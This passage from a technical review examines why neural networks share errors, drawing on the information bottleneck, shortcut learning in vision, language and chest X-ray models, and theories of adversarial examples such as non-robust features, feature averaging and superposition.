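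Training changed the shape of the curve even when the architecture stayed the same. ResNet-50 networks trained on distorted pictures came closer to the human curve but were less accurate than people. Those trained on many kinds of noise were more accurate than people, and their curvature fell below the human level. Architecture alone therefore cannot explain the difference between people and networks.

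A companion study, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026), examined whether people and networks confuse two categories more often in one direction than the other, such as calling many wolves dogs but few dogs wolves. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs and networks in 54%. In the unbalanced pairs, the two directions differed by an average of 4 percentage points for people and 14 for networks. Fifteen newer networks also showed fewer but larger imbalances than people.

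Part of the contrast may come from the amount of data, because more trials reveal more slight imbalances. The difference in strength is better supported, since every person showed weaker imbalances than the standard networks did. Training on noise made the networks' one-way mistakes weaker than people's, but they still covered fewer pairs.

Caglar and colleagues tested whether these imbalances explain the shape of the trade-off. Across real systems, most of the link between the imbalances and the shape disappeared once they took accuracy into account. In simulations with accuracy held equal, spreading weak imbalances over many pairs made the trade-off more efficient, and concentrating strong ones in a few categories made it less efficient.

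Networks might share this concentrated pattern and still make different errors. The category most often chosen by mistake varied with the type of damage, and it varied more for networks than for people. Both studies compare patterns of confusion between categories, so neither tests whether two systems fail on the same photographs.

### The information bottleneck

In rate-distortion theory, someone has to specify what each mistake costs. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced around 2000, derives the cost from something the system has to predict. It looks for the representation that minimises

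I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z)

X is the input, Y is the target (such as a label), and Z is the system's internal representation of X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits the representation keeps about the input, and I(Y;Z) is the number it provides about the target. The number β sets how much weight each bit about the target gets. If β is near zero, the best representation keeps nothing, and if β is very large, it keeps everything relevant to the target.

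In the animal example, suppose the target is whether the animal belongs to the dog family or the cat family. Each family makes up half the animals, so the target contains one bit. Keeping only the family gives a score of 1 − β, and keeping nothing gives 0. Lower scores are better, so the family is worth keeping if β is above 1. Distinguishing all four animals takes 1.47 bits and adds no information about the family, so its score of 1.47 − β is always worse than keeping only the family.

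The best representation therefore makes no mistakes on the original task but cannot distinguish dogs from wolves. If the village later asks whether an animal is wild, the most accurate answer from that representation is always "no", which is wrong for every wolf and lynx. Any other system that kept only the family and answered as accurately as it could would make the same errors.

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that deep networks learn such representations. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network's layers first gained information about both the input and the label, then lost information about the input during a second, longer phase of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the second phase was why networks generalise well. If that were true, any well-trained network would have discarded most of what its task did not require, and one could predict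 many of its failures from the task alone.

### Do networks really discard it?

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. When they replaced the tanh activation function with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared.

They traced the difference to how mutual information was measured. Researchers had divided each unit's range of outputs into 30 bins and treated all values in a bin as identical. Tanh outputs always lie between −1 and 1. As weights grow during training, most of these outputs move into the two end bins, so the measured information falls towards one bit per unit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and do not pile up in this way.

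Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising. But when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the layers lost information about that part while the network was learning the task, rather than in a separate phase. The total information about the input could keep rising throughout.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). An ordinary network has no randomness once it is trained, so the same input always produces the same internal state. With tanh units, different inputs almost always produce different states, even if the differences are tiny. The true mutual information for the 4,096 equally likely inputs in the original experiment is therefore 12 bits throughout training, whatever the network learns. If inputs can vary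 continuously, it is infinite.

Goldfeld and colleagues showed, however, that the binned measurements tracked a real change during training, as the states for inputs with the same label clustered more closely together. Adding a little random noise inside the networks made mutual information meaningful, and it fell when the clusters tightened. In a network without noise, clustering makes the differences between inputs hard to use but does not erase them.

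Later studies disagree about how common compression is. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the measurement to each network's activity and found compression even in networks whose activation functions don't limit outputs the way tanh does. The amount varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study that found compression in ReLU networks when the input contained irrelevant information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a measure that emphasises what inputs reveal only in combination, and reports compression phases where the standard measure finds none.

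Modern language models may discard less than the original theory implied. Their residual connections tend to limit compression, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work showing that even late layers contain rich information about the input. An error therefore doesn't prove that the network has lost the relevant detail, and retraining its last step may be enough to correct the error. Because starting weights vary, two networks of the same design are also less likely to lose exactly the same details.

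### Language models and benchmark scores

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the bottleneck to language models, with the preceding text as the input and the following text as the target. During training, the representations of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model first gained information about the following text and then lost information about the preceding text. A 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but a 1-billion-parameter version never compressed its input much.

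They then compared 47 finished models from six families. For each model, they divided the information it keeps about the target by the information it keeps about the input, so a higher ratio means a larger share of what the model keeps is useful for prediction. The ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. It predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions. The average correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much a model's representations revealed about which of two answers people preferred.

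These results are scores and don't identify particular errors. Conklin and colleagues found that models from different developers ended up near the same point on the theoretical limit, and suggest that the models have similar information structures. But a point on that graph gives only two quantities of information. The village that called all pets dogs and the one that called them all cats would occupy the same point, although they misname different animals.

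The measurements also depend on an approximation similar to binning, which Saxe and Goldfeld criticised in earlier work. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure a model's true information content. They use the same text and method for every model, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute values.

### Rare cases

Efficient compression favours common inputs. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* describes how people notice small changes in a line's angle more easily when the line is nearly vertical or horizontal. Human perception is generally more sensitive to what is common in the visual environment.

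Information about rare cases can also disappear before a network starts to learn. In *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) treat the training set as a compressed version of the world, which the learning algorithm then decodes. Their lower limit on a learner's error has separate terms for overfitting and for a mismatch between the learner's inductive bias and the task. In the animal example, a random sample of 20 animals has about a 36% chance of containing no wolves. If several learners trained on such a sample fail on wolves, their shared data may be the reason.

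Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that real data often have a long tail of many small groups, each with only one or two training examples. A learner cannot distinguish a meaningless oddity from the only example of a group that will appear again. If there are enough such groups, ignoring all the lone examples reduces accuracy, so the best learner has to memorise their labels. Forgetting details can therefore harm generalisation, contrary to the original claim about the compression phase.

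Compressing a trained network can bring these errors back. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues studied pruning, which shrinks a network by removing many of its weights. Pruning barely changed overall accuracy, but the errors it added were concentrated in certain classes and images. The affected images were often unusual or ambiguous, and unpruned networks also classified them less accurately. Rate-distortion theory does not directly predict this result, because pruning removes parts of the network rather than details of an input. Pruned networks must also share some errors because the images are difficult.

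*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) links hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to rare facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. This result assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly accurate and that it answers rather than admitting ignorance. The paper also argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

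A larger network could not recover a birthday that its training text never mentioned. Two models trained on the same text would lack the same birthdays even if their designs had nothing in common. They would tend to fail on the same questions, but with 365 possible dates, they could easily give different wrong answers.

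## Do different networks take the same shortcuts?

Shortcuts cause systematic errors that two networks could share. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish shortcuts from overfitted rules, which fit the training examples but fail on held-out examples from the same source. A shortcut also works on those held-out examples and fails only on examples from elsewhere, where the intended rule still works.

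Researchers trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape and location each predicted the label, and so did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when location stopped predicting the label. A convolutional network would have avoided this shortcut because its design treats every position alike.

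In this account, a shortcut needs both an opportunity in the data, such as the highways in the car photographs, and a learner that takes it. Two networks may therefore share a shortcut because they have the same bias, the same opportunity in their data, or both.

### Texture and shape

The best-known example comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They had people and four convolutional networks sort the pictures into 16 categories, then counted how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture.

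| Observer | Share of these answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks leaned towards texture, but by very different amounts. If AlexNet and VGG-16 had always answered with either the shape or the texture, these figures would mean that the two networks both chose texture for somewhere between 40% and 57% of the pictures. Networks biased in the same direction can therefore still give different answers for many pictures.

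Texture was a good cue in the training data. A version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches 9 pixels wide had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70% of the time, compared with 93% for the ordinary network. To make texture uninformative while keeping the shapes, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The small-patch network, trained and tested on these pictures, scored only 10% on the same measure. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of its answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the originals.

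Some newer models follow shape without this treatment. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) reports 87% shape answers for a very large vision transformer, a design that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. That model also had far more training data than the 2018 networks, so the result does not isolate the effect of the design. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) tested models that answer written questions about pictures, and raised one model's share of shape answers from 49% to 72% by rewording the question, without retraining.

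### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a shortcut in models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The training data was MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. In MNLI, when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, the first usually implies the second. A model that relies on this overlap would conclude from "The nurse thanked the pilot" that the pilot thanked the nurse.

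McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Relying on overlap gives the wrong answer for half of them. They tested four models with very different designs:

- a model that ignores word order
- a model that reads words in sequence
- a model that uses a diagram of each sentence's grammar
- BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text

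All four models did well on held-out MNLI pairs. On HANS, they were nearly always right when overlap gave the right answer. When overlap gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

The difficulty of the examples does not explain this pattern. Online workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and did about equally well whether or not word overlap gave the right answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

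The training data explain much of this shared failure. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them by treating negation as a separate cue. When they added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set, most of the errors disappeared. The model that ignores word order still failed where word order mattered, because it cannot represent the difference.

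Although the four models shared a shortcut, their designs affected which errors they made. Trained on the same data, the grammar-based model did better than the other three on some kinds of sentence. BERT did best on others, but its errors were uneven. It was right on 39% of the pairs in which two people joined by "and" become subject and object, but on none of the pairs that swap subject and object.

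Adding counterexamples can also create a new shortcut. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some kinds of sentence out of the added pairs. Every passive sentence that remained was paired with a sentence it did not imply, and BERT then misclassified every pair in which a passive sentence did imply the second sentence.

BERT's successors did better on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu and colleagues (2020) traced such gains to the few counterexamples already in the training data. Pretraining made the models better at using these counterexamples, but where they were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

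### Chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from journal articles and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two collections, medical or not, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

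DeGrave and colleagues scored each network by the probability that it rates a random positive X-ray above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks scored above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the collections used for training. On X-rays from other hospitals, they scored 0.76 or 0.70, depending on the training dataset, which means they lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

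One cue was the letter that hospitals place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, because its style differed between the collections. In one example, the researchers moved the letter from a positive X-ray to a negative one, and the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Putting the negative X-ray's letter on the positive one lowered the estimate, but the network still classified that X-ray as positive. The position of the patient's shoulders also affected the network's answers.

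DeGrave and colleagues expected fewer shortcuts in their second dataset, whose X-rays all came from one region of Spain. But the negative X-rays came from a single hospital, the positive ones came from several, and the two collections covered different periods. Networks trained on this dataset also lost accuracy on X-rays from elsewhere. A network can score well at a new hospital and still be using a shortcut, because some cues, such as the patient's sex, may predict the disease in both places.

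They also tested two simpler models, AlexNet and logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Both lost at least as much accuracy. However, the inputs to the logistic regression came from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so all three models depended on convolutional networks and the comparison covers a narrow range of designs.

DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that hospitals rarely, if ever, used such models for diagnosis. Newer medical models still take shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) edited X-rays to add or remove one condition at a time, and used them to test models trained to recognise many conditions. Many publicly available models treated signs of one disease as evidence of others, so sicker patients tended to get higher scores for every condition. Training on the edited X-rays removed this shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged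 In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which models detect a collapsed lung by looking for the chest drain used to treat it. Patients who have not yet been treated don't have a drain.

That paper also cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no architecture was consistently robust to a change of collection. Its conclusion was that the datasets, rather than the network designs, were the main cause of failure. The result doesn't establish this, because the architectures could all have failed through a shared bias. Changing the data is a more direct test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast that reveal the COVID-19 label. It found them in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical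 professionals, so a bias towards using such differences would do no harm there.

### When every cue works equally well

Researchers can isolate the bias by giving a network several cues that all predict the label perfectly. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, with a setup much like the red-circle example. Their simple pictures showed objects that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In training, all four cues changed together. In testing, they varied independently, so the network's answers showed which cue it was using. With three classes, a network that uses only colour gets every picture right if colour decides the label, and a third of them right if any other cue does.

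A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all relied overwhelmingly on colour in experiments that were each repeated ten times with different starting weights. The ResNet also made some use of size, less of shape and less still of orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the main cue. In photographs of faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, followed by gender and then age, although these preferences were weaker.

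Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by complexity. They looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The full-sized ResNet used the cues in the same order. One would also expect this order if random weights produce simple rules more often, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found.

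To test whether colour rules take up more of the space of possible weights, the researchers trained networks to rely on each of the four cues, using data in which only that cue predicted the label. They then changed the weights by random amounts and retrained the networks on data in which every cue worked. The colour network went back to using colour even after large changes, and the other networks switched to colour more as the changes grew larger. Far more sets of weights therefore seem to lead to colour than to orientation. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment sampled weights near those of only a few networks, all ResNets. By this measure, shape also came ahead of size, although the ResNet had favoured size over shape.

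The agreement between three such different designs is good evidence that they share a bias. But part of that bias may come from how the pictures were encoded. All three received pixels that each encode colour directly, whereas they had to work out orientation from many pixels together.

### Easy cues and reliable cues

In real data, the easiest cue is often less reliable than the right one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They encoded two cues in lists of 100 numbers. The core cue indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up, so it accounted for more of the variation in the input.

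Even an ideal classifier gives some weight to an imperfect cue, so Hermann and colleagues counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. When the cues were equally reliable, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than on the other cue even when it was less reliable. The bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations showed the bias, but those with linear activations, which can compute only weighted sums, showed almost none.

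They also derived the trade-off for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. If a is a cue's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of

a × μ

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available (1.28 / 1.04). In a linear network, availability doesn't affect which cue has more influence. The proof relies on several approximations, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

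The same trade-off appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when it was the less reliable cue. They then used photographs of birds against land or water. As the background became a better predictor in training, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy.

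This helps explain why networks so often use backgrounds and textures, which cover much of a picture. But a cue's availability may not be fixed. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose as the cue correlated more strongly with the label.

### Shared bias or shared opportunity?

Given these findings, the rise from 22% to 81% in the experiment with repainted pictures shows that the data can overcome the bias towards texture, but not that the bias has gone. Repainting made texture almost useless for prediction, so even a learner with a strong texture bias would have had to use shape. The same applies to the extra sentence pairs that reduced reliance on word overlap.

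Comparing different designs trained on the same data gives better evidence against a bias common to all learners. The grammar-based model avoided some of the overlap errors, and linear networks were nearly unbiased by availability. But the designs that Scimeca and colleagues compared are closer to those in wide use, and they mostly took the same shortcuts. Most modern networks probably tend to use whichever cue is easiest to extract, while their architecture and earlier training affect which cue that is. In Shah's experiments, networks of the same design came to depend on different cues when no cue was simplest. This suggests that agreement between networks also depends on one cue being clearly easier than the rest.

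Commercial models can share a shortcut too. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or a three-stripe sports logo with a fourth stripe. The models counted the legs or stripes correctly only about 17% of the time on average. Most of their wrong answers were the usual number, so models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer. Dogs have four legs in almost any large collection of photographs, so even models trained on entirely separate collections could learn to answer "four" without counting.

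## Do inductive biases explain adversarial examples?

Shortcuts cause errors when conditions change, but adversarial examples cause errors through changes so small that people may not notice them.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described adversarial examples in image networks. For a correctly classified picture, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the picture instead of the weights. It succeeded for every picture and network they tried. Small changes led AlexNet to classify a varied set of photographs as ostriches. Across 64 AlexNet examples, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture.

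Random noise causes far fewer errors than targeted changes, even when the noise is larger. One small network misclassified every handwritten digit in its training set after targeted changes averaging about 0.06. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the digits.

Targeted changes are more powerful than random ones because their effects add up. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a picture has 784 pixels, as these digits do, and every weight is either 1 or −1. If each pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 7.84. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.28. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the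 cause.

This arithmetic shows that a rule is fragile if it relies on many small contributions, but it does not explain why training produces such rules or whether a different learner would avoid them.

### Useful but fragile patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. If the label y is either 1 or −1, a feature is useful when

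average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst small change, δ, to every input:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Suppose the shape of an animal's ears and a faint pattern in its fur both have an average of 0.6. A small change to the picture can shift the ear feature by at most 0.1 but the fur feature by as much as 2. After the worst change, the ear feature still averages 0.5, but the fur feature averages −1.4, which points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does not penalize a network for using the fur feature.

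To test whether such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat.
3. They stored the altered picture, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the result.
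5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

Because the labels were random, the visible content of the pictures was almost useless for predicting them, and the new network could learn only from the tiny alterations. It still recognised many real cats, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, not just meaningless quirks of the first network.

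The alterations might also have added faint traces of visible cat features, and Gabriel Goh found that such traces could explain a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment deals with this objection. Ilyas and colleagues gave each class a fixed wrong label, so every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats, which would lower its test score. The network trained on these labels still scored 43.7%.

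They also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a robust network produced by adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's internal state matched its state for the original. The adjusted picture then contained the features that the robust network used, and little else that predicted the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

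In these experiments, the same training method gave robust or fragile networks depending on the data. But Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple artificial dataset where some rules are both perfectly accurate and robust, yet standard training learns an accurate but fragile one, so the learner's inductive bias matters there too. They also note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful, so non-robust features do not explain every case.

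### Training that averages features

Suppose a network has to tell animals from vehicles, with 50 kinds of each. Each picture gets a resemblance score of 1 for its own kind and 0 for the other 99. One accurate rule is to add up the animal scores, add up the vehicle scores, and pick the category with the higher total. For a cat, the totals are 1 and 0. An attacker can lower each of the 50 animal scores by 0.01 and raise each of the 50 vehicle scores by 0.01. Both totals are then 0.5, and a slightly larger change makes the rule classify the cat as a vehicle.

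Another accurate rule checks each kind separately and ignores weak resemblances. After the same attack, the cat score is 0.99 and no other score is above 0.01, so the answer stays correct. If the kinds are directions at right angles, the attack has length 0.1, while pictures of two different kinds are about 1.41 apart. Min and Vidal (2024) calculate in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that this second type of rule can withstand attacks of length up to about 0.71. The averaging rule becomes easier to defeat as the number of kinds grows, because with K kinds an attack of length 1/√K is enough.

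In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that training can lead to a fragile network even though a robust one exists. Their result covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with either of two standard loss functions by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training examples must be nearly perpendicular to each other, and there must be fewer of them than each input has dimensions.

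They first constructed a robust network in which each hidden unit responds to a single training example. For inputs made of d numbers and scaled to length √d, changing this network's answer takes a perturbation proportional to √d, which is about the best possible. They then showed that gradient flow ends at networks whose answers a perturbation proportional to √(d/m) can change, where m is the number of training examples. If d and m grow in proportion, the robust network tolerates increasingly large perturbations, but the trained network's tolerance stays the same.

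The proof uses an earlier result that gradient flow, roughly speaking, approaches a network with small weights that still classifies every example with a fixed margin of confidence. In the animal example, averaging allows the squares of the weights to add up to only about 14 for each class, while a separate unit for every kind needs at least 100. Keeping weights small at a fixed margin also gives linear classifiers the greatest robustness, but it makes these two-layer networks fragile.

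Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed two of the restrictions by assuming that the data form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and that the clusters are few compared with the input dimensions. The training set can then be large, and the result also applies to new examples. They proved that gradient flow reaches networks that are accurate on new examples but vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even though robust networks exist. So the bias that prevents harmful overfitting also causes the vulnerability. The perturbation depends on the data, not the individual network, which could help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

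Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that the weights themselves converge to averages of the cluster centres. Their proof assumes exactly perpendicular clusters, very small starting weights, and training of only the first layer. They also proved that finer labels solve the problem in this setting. A network trained to name each of the 100 kinds learns them separately, and can then be used to build a robust animal-or-vehicle classifier. They found averaging again in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where finer labels also improved robustness.

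Min and Vidal kept the coarse labels but changed the activation function, raising the output of ReLU to a power and rescaling it so that weak resemblances count for far less. With a power of 3, a resemblance of 0.01 contributes about a millionth as much as a resemblance of 1. Their theorems show that a classifier is robust if it detects each kind within a label separately, but not if it averages the kinds together. Their claim that training reaches the robust classifier is partly a conjecture, which their experiments support. On real datasets, two-layer networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks.

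These results are the clearest evidence that inductive bias can cause adversarial examples, because changing the activation changes the outcome while the data stay the same. But real photographs do not form perpendicular clusters, and the proofs do not cover deep networks. Frei and colleagues describe several other theorems showing that small adversarial perturbations exist in networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that most convolutional networks have them. If networks are vulnerable before training, the data cannot be the only source of the vulnerability. However, training may remove or replace these weaknesses, so the theorems do not explain why trained networks are fragile.

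### Crowded representations

A network can also become fragile because of how it stores features. Researchers often treat each feature as a direction in the network's internal state. If the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. Superposition saves space, like the compression methods discussed earlier, and it usually does little harm because most features are absent from most inputs.

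An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, even though the target is absent.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. The network packs in more features when each one appears less often, so they could control superposition by changing the data. Across 30 trained versions, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network stores features in opposite pairs. They then used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, and this reduced superposition.

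Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in ResNet18, a standard image network, because no method exists for controlling superposition in a real model. Nobody can measure it directly in a real model either, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct an internal state from a small number of features. Reconstruction should be harder when more features share the same space. ResNet18's internal states were easier to reconstruct after stronger adversarial training, which suggests less superposition. But adversarial training might also make them easier to reconstruct by simplifying them in some other way.

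They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features each picture activated. In the last layer, pictures altered by a strong, multi-step attack activated about 2.8 times as many features as unaltered pictures did, while those altered by a weaker, one-step attack activated only 2% more. The result for the strong attack fits the idea that attackers combine many small interferences.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) uses a task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The researchers could therefore exclude cases in which an attack changed the correct class. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer that may have fewer dimensions than there are classes.

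The most effective attack can be calculated from the overlap between the stored classes. Attacks found by a standard search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated attack, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

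They then trained vision transformers on real images with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten classes, the overlap between classes in this layer predicted such side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded on the wider networks, so overlap in this layer cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier layers could also contain superposition, but the main experiments did not examine them.

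Superposition can occur without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained ordinary vision transformers with increasing weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. The networks' internal states occupied fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A preference for small weights could therefore increase both this kind of vulnerability and the averaging kind. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but have not shown it is necessary.

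### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorists argue that any classifier would have adversarial examples because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Suppose inputs were spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, and a classifier was wrong on 1% of them. Wherever the errors were, at least half of all inputs would be within a distance of about 4% of the sphere's radius from an error, whereas two randomly chosen inputs would typically be 141% of the radius apart.

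On a sphere in thousands of dimensions, almost the entire surface lies close to any given equator, so even a small region of errors is near most inputs. By contrast, if the errors formed a round patch covering 1% of the Earth, half of the Earth's surface would be more than 8,000 kilometres from it.

If real images were like this, replacing the learner would not help much unless the new one made almost no errors. Min and Vidal cite proofs that, for certain distributions of data, no robust classifier exists. They also cite a 2023 result by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. Photographs probably meet this condition, since an image with random pixels almost never looks like anything. Most of these tiny changes don't fool people, which also suggests that photographs can be classified robustly.

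Geometry may therefore make attacks easier without making them inevitable. In the settings that Vardi, Frei and their colleagues studied, robust networks exist even in very high dimensions, but training does not produce them.

### Data, learner or neither?

| Explanation | Main cause | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Data | Some adversarial examples do not use them |
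| Averaging of features | Learner, when the labels are coarse | Proofs cover only two-layer networks and simplified data |
| Superposition | Learner's limited space, with an arrangement that depends on the data | Nobody can control it in real models |
| High-dimensional geometry | Neither a particular learner nor particular patterns in the data | Real images are not spread evenly |

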